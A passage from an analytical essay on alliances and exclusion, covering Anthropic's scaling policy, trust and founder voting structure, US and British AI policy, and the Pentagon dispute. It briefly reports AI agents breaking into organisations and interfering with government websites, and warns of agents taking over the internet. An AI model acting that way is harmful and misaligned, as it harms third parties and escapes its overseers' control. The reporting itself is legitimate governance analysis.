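The larger change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had achieved a good deal. It had pushed the company's teams to build better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks.

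Anthropic then explained why it was abandoning much of the original design:

- **Measurement.** Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness.
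- **Feasibility.** One company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The first two reasons explain why the policy had failed to persuade others, but not why Anthropic should stop applying it to itself. When the tests were ambiguous, the company had applied the stricter safeguards. The third reason explains much more, because a company that must pause until it has certain safeguards must pause indefinitely if nobody can build them. Anthropic could have kept its promise by stopping. It could also have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but Anthropic says it rejected that option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

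Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade its own progress. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts chosen by Anthropic must review the report with little or nothing blacked out, but the company's models at the time did not yet require a review. A narrower pledge to delay development remains, which applies if the company's leaders judge both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

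Supporters therefore gave up a firm promise and got more information. In Boix and Svolik's model, information protects allies only while they can still act on it. A risk report revealing a serious security gap would help employees prepared to refuse work or regulators who can impose fines, but it would do little for a donor whose money the company has already spent.

Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy California's law, separate from its own scaling policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". If he is right, the promises that a state can enforce may be weaker than the ones that attracted Anthropic's supporters.

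### The trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, as well as shareholders' returns. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the main addition to this legal form. The form allows directors to put the mission first, but without the trust, ordinary shareholders would still choose all the directors. The trust holds a special share that lets it choose some of them.

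The trust started with one of five board seats and was to gain a majority later. It was deliberately weaker than the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Worried investors and customers asked whether a similar dismissal could happen at Anthropic, and the company's general counsel told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to the company while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Both may have been right, because the trustees could not dismiss a chief executive themselves but could choose directors who would.

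Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity or share in the profits. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In the spring of 2026 the company announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, but a director resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written in October before the listing, counts seven board seats, four of them for the trust, including one that was vacant. The trust's three sitting directors were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors until the trust filled the vacant seat.

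The choice of trustees matters as much as their powers. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, listed them in a forum comment in 2026 as the health charity leader Neil Buddy Shah, the foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought the trust represented concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well. The AI safety specialists had left. This was not clearly exclusion, since one of them, Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the US government, but the trust did not replace him with someone who had the same concerns.

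### The founders' share

Before the listing, the founders created a company called Founder LLC to hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe the classes of shares set out in the prospectus:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but generally has no vote on other matters |
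| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
| A | The public and other shareholders, including the founders personally | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general vote, except where the law requires one |

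The weight of the founders' share adjusts automatically, so they keep 50.1 per cent even if Anthropic issues more stock. They own only about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Amodei does not control the 50.1 per cent alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four founders are therefore enough to decide its vote. If they support a proposal, it passes by 50.1 to 49.9 even if the other three founders and every public shareholder oppose it.

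According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, when the founders have no majority, their share follows the votes of the Class A shareholders, subject to a quorum. If those shareholders vote 80 to 20 against a proposal, the founders' 50.1 per cent is split in the same proportion, and the proposal fails. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders cannot agree.

The founders' share can also expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The trust would keep its right to choose most directors, and ordinary shareholders would decide the rest.

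### Who can overrule the trust?

Fortune (2026) reported in June that, before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's role. Scholars whose work Fortune described nonetheless rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. loops found no such power for investors in the company's certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

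The new structure gives employees a role in this. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to give its staff a special class of stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October prospectus, that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but his summary does not give the vote they would need. Libnanews' account of the final prospectus mentions that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment but does not state them.

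The threshold for that vote could determine whether the trust is a real restraint. A popular chief executive could probably win a bare majority of employees in a crisis, but if the rule required 85 per cent, a safety-minded minority could protect the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust is an outside enforcer against the founders only when they act without the support of most of their staff.

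### A dispute, step by step

Suppose that in 2027 the trustees want to postpone a training run until outside reviewers finish their work, while all seven founders want to start it immediately.

1. The trustees cannot order a postponement or dismiss Amodei. They can replace their directors with four people who favour waiting.
2. If the trust has filled all four of its seats, the board votes four to three to postpone. The founders' 50.1 per cent does not help them, because this is a decision for the board and not for shareholders, and their share cannot remove the trust's directors. If Amodei refused to obey, the same majority could normally replace him.
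3. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, the board divides three to three. Under the rule that applied in October 2026, Amodei would break the tie and the training run would start. (loops expected the company to amend its certificate again before the listing, so this rule may have changed.)
4. If the founders lose on the board, they can ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust.
5. The employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The trust's directors would then have a legal majority and no one to train or study the models.

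The employees could therefore decide the outcome in either of the last two steps. Many joined because of the company's safety practices, but they also own shares, which a long postponement could make less valuable. OpenAI's staff had a large share sale coming up when they sided with Altman. Anthropic's employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, so they depend a little less on the price in any one week.

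The founders might also be the ones who want an expensive pause, while directors with ordinary business backgrounds think it unnecessary. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. If he is right, strengthening the trust would not always make the company more cautious, and supporters would have to ask which side was more worried about the technology at the time.

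### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January. Pre-training is the first major stage in making a model, when it learns from a huge body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted better protection for its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and higher standards of alignment before training began.

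Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

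Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, both internally and to customers. Scripps News describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. Most other coverage focuses on the delay in training.

It is difficult to estimate how much Anthropic lost by pausing. Six weeks is substantial when competitors are a few months apart, as Amodei argues. Anthropic had also committed to $69.8 billion of purchases and leases within a year, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and presumably has to pay for much of that capacity whether or not a new model is training on it. But investors did not seem to mind, as the shares were up 8 per cent that day, according to the Financial Times as cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. OpenAI had also reported a pause in September, so Anthropic may have fallen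 behind by less than six weeks.

When Amodei first called for slower development in September, some readers dismissed his essay as marketing for the coming share sale, as Alberto records in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The timing of the delay weakens that cynical explanation, because Anthropic had already sold the shares by the end of November. The delay was slight, but Anthropic slowed down on its own, which Mowshowitz had not expected. A month earlier, he had concluded from the prospectus that the company would admit evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

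Amodei has rejected any general halt as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise that point. The 2023 policy was an attempt to settle this in advance with fixed thresholds. Without them, the decision depends much more on the judgement of the people who would have to stop.

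### What outsiders can see

Anthropic promised independent evaluators employee-like access before OpenAI did, and Amodei says evaluators have since begun work inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz called the promise excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept it. He does not accuse them of bad faith. Full access is expensive and inconvenient, and it exposes trade secrets even when a company has nothing shameful to hide.

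The company has also published embarrassing facts about itself. In July 2026 it announced that its models had broken into three organisations, a discovery it made by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It did so nine days after OpenAI admitted its own break-in, when other developers were under pressure to check. But outsiders might never have found the intrusions if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

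Employees can also make information public. Alberto credits Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon's resignation, and his post about it, with bringing safety concerns to a mass audience before Amodei's September essay. Coxon's resignation shows that a departing employee can still put pressure on the company, though it does not by itself show exclusion.

### Growing power or strong competition?

Critics argue that Anthropic weakened its promises as it grew into one of the most valuable companies in the world. It dropped the promise about ASL-4 by the time it needed ASL-3 safeguards, and dropped the wider duty to pause before it reached the levels at which a pause would have hurt it most. Mowshowitz also notes that its prospectus mentions the danger to human survival only briefly and treats recursive self-improvement as central to the business. According to his summary, Anthropic told investors that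 it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Five weeks later Amodei proposed legal limits on the same process. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to everyone, but they give supporters little idea of what Anthropic would do if no such law passed.

Defenders reply that the founders share their supporters' aim and have set up the company so that investors cannot force them to abandon it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Anthropic has also accepted setbacks for its principles outside safety research, including a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Shareholders of an ordinary listed company would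 probably fight a decision to postpone its main product eleven days after the largest share offering in history, but Anthropic's shareholders could not win such a fight.

Both sides can cite the founders' share to support their case, because it protects whatever the founders decide. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the arrangement could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it also concentrates authority in a small group. The arrangement does not protect supporters if the founders change their minds.

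The reason Anthropic gave for version 3.0 suggests a better test. The commitment problem predicts that a lead actor will break its promises once it no longer needs its allies. Anthropic said almost the opposite, that it had to loosen its promises because it was too weak to act alone while rivals pressed ahead. If that was the real reason, the company should become stricter as its lead grows, and its surviving pledge to delay should take effect when it is far enough ahead. If the critics are right, it will find new reasons not to delay as its lead grows. The evidence so far fits either view, because Anthropic has never had a long lead. The November delay is modest evidence for the defenders, but it came when the company had just raised more money than ever before and its main rival had also reported a pause.

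January will be a smaller test. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Waiting longer would be more informative if a competitor had released a better model in the meantime. If the company started on time, its decision would be hard to interpret unless evaluators could say whether it had met the standards it set in November.

The trust's conduct would also help show which of the two readings is right. Supporters would have more reason to regard it as independent if it has ever chosen or removed a director against the founders' wishes, or if it fills a seat with someone whose main concern is that humans could lose control of AI. Anthropic could also publish the trust agreement. In Myerson's model, a leader gains by letting his supporters see, before the battle, that they could remove him. Anthropic's founders still need researchers who can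 choose other employers, so they have the same reason to show that the trust could overrule them.

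## Governments as the safety ally: the United States and Britain, 2023 to 2026

Only a government can require every developer to test its models, so many safety advocates backed governments as well as companies. In 2023 and 2024 they obtained a reporting requirement in the United States and national testing institutes in both the United States and Britain. By mid-2025 the reporting requirement had ended and both institutes had new names.

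Khomeini and Hitler dropped their partners after winning, but the American advocates lost the reporting requirement because an opponent who owed them nothing replaced the president who had granted it.

### What advocates obtained

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the federal government, explain how it was protecting the model from theft, and hand over the results of its safety tests. Few models, if any, were that large in 2023, so the duty was mainly for later ones. The order did not require a model to pass the tests, and it gave officials no new power to stop a release.

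The American and British governments announced AI safety institutes within days of each other, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. The institutes would test advanced models and develop better tests. Neither could demand access to a model, so both relied on developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release. Paul Christiano, who left Anthropic's trust that year, became the institute's head of AI safety.

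The advocates now had people inside the government and a flow of information. But the reporting duty came from an executive order, which the next president could revoke. The atomic scientists had obtained a more durable Act in 1946, which only Congress could change.

### One repeal and two new names

The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Associated Press reported that his administration also cancelled the requirement to share test results.

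The administration kept the American institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new role was to serve as the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. OpenAI had suggested something similar that March. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* describes OpenAI's proposal for a "reimagined" institute, where companies would cooperate voluntarily and in return gain protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Anthropic, however, recommended in its submission that the government require tests if evidence emerged of critical national security risks.

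Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Conservative government that founded it had lost the election of July 2024, and the new Labour government kept it. When Labour changed the name, it also told the institute to concentrate on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and to stop working on bias or freedom of speech. This was a much smaller loss than the American repeal for advocates whose main fear was catastrophe, but people who worried about discrimination had more reason to complain.

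Both institutes outlasted the governments that created them. CAISI still evaluates some of the largest developers' models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Conrad Stosz, its former head, said that the companies now calling for scrutiny were not asking CAISI for more of it. They preferred to set the terms of their own audits and choose the evaluators. Andrew Strait, who recently left the British institute, said that there are no universal standards for testing AI systems' safety.

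A voluntary institute has little power over a developer that doesn't want to cooperate, and the reporting duty was most useful against such developers. But CAISI's survival makes the loss easier to reverse, because a later government that wanted compulsory tests would have an agency that already knew how to run them.

The government still had some power over AI models after the repeal. Earlier in 2026 it cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). Both companies complied until the government reversed the orders. A president who dislikes general rules may still intervene in particular cases, but advocates can't predict when he will.

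### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's sharpest quarrel with a safety-minded company was over the military's use of its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

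In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI would make possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that originated in fears of sabotage by hostile suppliers. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Advocates had welcomed Biden's use of the Act to obtain safety test results, but under his successor the same power became a threat to a developer's safety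 limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to defence. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

His department evidently still wanted Claude. On 4 March its chief negotiator sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Anthropic therefore had some leverage, but the Pentagon's other vendors reduced it, much as a supporter has less leverage over a leader who has many possible replacements.

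In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also held that the designation broke the law it relied on, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

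**The appeals ruling.** The designation under the second law went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). His reasoning about a supplier's influence over its models went roughly as follows:

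1. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Manipulation need not be malicious, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Training determines how the product behaves, so it counts as manipulation even if the motive is good.
3. Anthropic also wanted to limit two military uses by contract. It could train a model to enforce those limits, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage", in a phrase that MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes.

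The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerned the company's actions, not its reasons, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

The two courts differed less on the technical facts than their rulings suggest. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once it had delivered it to the Pentagon, and the government no longer claimed otherwise. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the appeals court was concerned with Anthropic's influence before delivery, through training and possible later versions. The Pentagon and its cloud providers reduce that risk by testing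 each new model before using it, but they cannot test every situation. Safety researchers say the same about tests for dangerous behaviour.

The majority's argument is too broad, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so manipulates its product in this sense. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that was open about its safety restrictions.

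The strongest argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government, not its suppliers, should decide how to fight. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. But the Pentagon could have protected that principle by buying from someone else, and the principle cannot justify forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on work unrelated to defence. In terms of the degrees of exclusion, ending the contract counts as removal from a post and the wider boycott as punishment.

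The rulings have so far undone most of the punishment, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work. The rest of the government may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

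### The request to slow down

While the appeal was pending, more than 1,000 people at AI companies petitioned the same administration for help. They published the petition on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Altman did not sign, though he said the same day that the industry might have to pace itself.

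The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The signers wanted the ability to slow development later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though news reports often described the petition as a call to do so. They appealed to the government on the grounds that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The full text appears in a post by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which counts 1,224 signatures.

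Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities now. Recursive self-improvement had begun, he wrote, and a more capable group of AI agents that behaved like the ones in the July break-in could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, and wanted the government's help with each:

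- Governments would require other developers to match Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Because competition law may forbid such agreements between rivals, the US government would have to allow some of them.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

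Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within a day. Business Today reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported him, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the companies could cooperate on safety without a waiver from competition law.

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against the technology. He and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that restraint would hand the lead to China. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes a more careful reply from Trump's adviser David Sacks. Sacks wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should slow down, and he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they also had a selfish motive, since they could face enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

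Sacks was right that a company can act alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run that November, but he did not answer the signers' argument about competition. Some critics of the industry shared his suspicion of the chief executives' motives. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that the talk was wasting political will that could have achieved something. That suspicion fits the executives better than the hundreds of employees who had signed in July.

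### A pact of 308 words

On 29 September the White House hosted the chief executives for lunch, and six companies signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all three, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might one day become law.

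Trump called the accord "morally binding" but acknowledged that it was not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for getting the companies to accept responsibility. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that voluntary commitments under Biden had at least included specific guidelines for testing and public reporting, which this accord lacks.

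The accord gave advocates part of Amodei's first step but left out the requirement. It does not limit the pace of development or provide for talks with other countries. Still, the administration had not shut out its critics entirely. Amodei took part and signed the accord, although Trump had threatened his company with criminal consequences in February.

Days later Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with US government websites. The White House answered that notifying the government of such incidents was "not optional". It evidently still expected developers to report to it, although it had cancelled the written rules on what some of them had to report.

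### Congress and the November election

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by the autumn. A bill introduced in September 2025 by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. In November 2025 Trump instead called for a single federal standard to replace "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (The Daily Beast, *Trump, 79, Repeats Himself in Social Posts 40 Minutes Apart*). The White House (2026) later published a national policy framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January.

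The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. AI was an issue in the campaign, largely because of data centres and jobs. Transformer judged that AI had probably decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

Trump can veto such a law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. But committees of the new Congress could use hearings and subpoenas, which he cannot veto, to recover some of the information that Biden's order used to provide.

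### Elections, courts and states

Elections regularly supply the challengers who keep a leader honest in Myerson's model, but they also replace the person who made the promise. Biden may have meant to keep his, but his supporters lost it when he left office. Advocates who ally with one party run this risk at every election, whereas a chief executive who controls his company might stay for decades.

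A later election can also reverse the effects of an earlier one. The next president could restore the reporting duty in a day, since repealing an order creates no legal obstacle to signing a new one. But the next presidential term doesn't begin until January 2029, and David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". Even a four-year exclusion might therefore cover the whole period in which safety rules would have mattered most.

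Courts gave Anthropic a remedy that OpenAI's early backers mostly lacked. It sued in its own name, and within six months a judge had found that the government had broken the law. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. The remedy was still slow and incomplete. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's needs in wartime than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business.

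A company can dismiss its critics or refuse to fund them, but the federal government can also prosecute its own. OpenAI's researchers could leave for Anthropic, whereas the government's critics have no rival federal government to join. In the same week that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished, Trump warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware and pointed to his government's criminal powers over AI companies. Nobody has prosecuted a company for asking for regulation, but punishing one prominent critic can warn the others, as in Oppenheimer's case.

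Safety advocates can also work through the states when the federal administration is hostile, as California's law on safety frameworks and its suit against OpenAI show. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's law. That takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling. A federal standard that overrides state laws could therefore set advocates back more than the repeal of Biden's order did, especially if it were weaker than the laws it replaced.

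## What the cases share, where they differ, and how common exclusion is

The table compares all seven cases on the five questions.

| Case | What did the allies contribute? | What did the lead actor promise? | Who could enforce it? | What changed when control became decisive? | What did the allies keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Crowds, administrators, religious endorsement | A republic in which clerics would only supervise | Nobody | Clerics rewrote the constitution, then removed group after group | One small party, barely; a few policies |
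| Germany | The chancellorship, votes for the Enabling Act | An unchanged cabinet, limits on the Act | The president and army, who did not act | Hitler made laws alone, then took over the presidency | Careers, for those who complied |
| South Africa | Old elite: the army and officials. Unions and communists: votes | Old elite: cabinet seats, jobs, rights. Unions and communists: a social programme | A court for the rights, nobody for the programme | The ANC won office but still needed others | Old elite: rights and jobs. Unions and communists: their alliance, some spending on poverty |
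| Atomic scientists | The idea and the research | Nothing about the bomb's use | Nobody | Officials blocked the petition | A civilian commission and, for some, advisory posts |
| OpenAI | Money, endorsement, research | Non-profit control, computing power, access | The board, later two attorneys general | Two directors lost their seats | A safety committee, limited outside checks |
| Anthropic | Early money, research, reputation | A pause if safeguards were not ready; a trust that picks most directors | The trust, within limits | Unsettled; the firm duty to pause ended | The trust, risk reports, a narrower pledge |
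| US and British governments | Expertise, political support | A reporting duty, testing institutes | Nobody for the duty | A new president repealed the duty | Both institutes, under new names |

Precise promises protected allies no better than vague ones. Hitler's partners had some of the most precise terms in the table and lost nearly all their power, while the atomic scientists had no promise and still won a civilian commission. It mattered more whether anyone could enforce the terms.

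Only four lead actors clearly gained decisive control: Khomeini, Hitler, the American government over the bomb, and Altman's management over OpenAI. Allies lost influence in all four cases. Decisive control makes exclusion easier, but allies can lose a policy without it. South Africa's unions lost their economic programme and Anthropic's supporters lost the firm duty to pause, although it isn't clear that either lead actor had stopped needing its allies.

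### Six mechanisms

Groups were most often excluded because they had lost their leverage. Khomeini's followers built their own armed force, the Nazis stopped needing the DNVP's votes, the army had a nearly finished bomb, and OpenAI found far more money than its first donors could offer. South Africa's old officials kept their leverage because the ANC could not replace them, and Anthropic's researchers have so far kept theirs. Lost leverage does not explain the repeal of Biden's order, since Trump had never depended on the people who wanted the order.

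Iran is the clearest case of divided allies helping to remove one another. Hugenberg did something similar in Germany when he pressed for the suppression of the Communists, who were never his allies but whose seats kept the Nazis short of a majority. At OpenAI, Sutskever supported Altman's return, which led to Toner and McCauley losing their board seats. Sutskever himself resigned six months later. The atomic scientists quarrelled but did not expel one another. Allies did not remove one another in South Africa or in the Anthropic case, where employees of OpenAI and Google instead filed a brief on Anthropic's behalf.

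Iran is also the best example of new bodies that bypassed old ones. Hitler mostly took over existing offices, and Trump needed no new body to repeal an order. Anthropic's founders created a company to hold their votes, but it cannot remove the trust's directors by itself. New bodies have also protected allies, as South Africa's court did. The Atomic Energy Commission both helped and harmed allies, taking the bomb project away from the army in 1947 and ruling against Oppenheimer in 1954. Whether a new body protects allies depends on who appoints its members and who has to obey them.

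Emergencies and foreign rivals made dissent look disloyal in Iran, in Germany and in the United States after the Soviet bomb test. At AI companies, competition has mostly made caution look like a competitive disadvantage rather than disloyalty, though Trump's warning to "Traitors, and Leakers" is closer to the older pattern. Dissent was largely not made to look disloyal in this way in South Africa, although the weak currency gave the government a reason not to wait for the unions.

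Control of information did the most harm to the atomic scientists, who could not find out what had happened to their petition. It also weakens OpenAI's critics and the American advocates who lost the test reports. Anthropic has partly done the opposite by publishing risk reports. Control of information was largely absent in Germany, where the conservative ministers read the drafts before approving them, and in Iran, where Khomeini's allies could watch the clerics build their institutions. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2016) that dictators usually purge rivals openly, partly to frighten everyone else. Saddam Hussein, for example, announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty. Secrecy therefore probably matters more for ignoring allies than for removing them.

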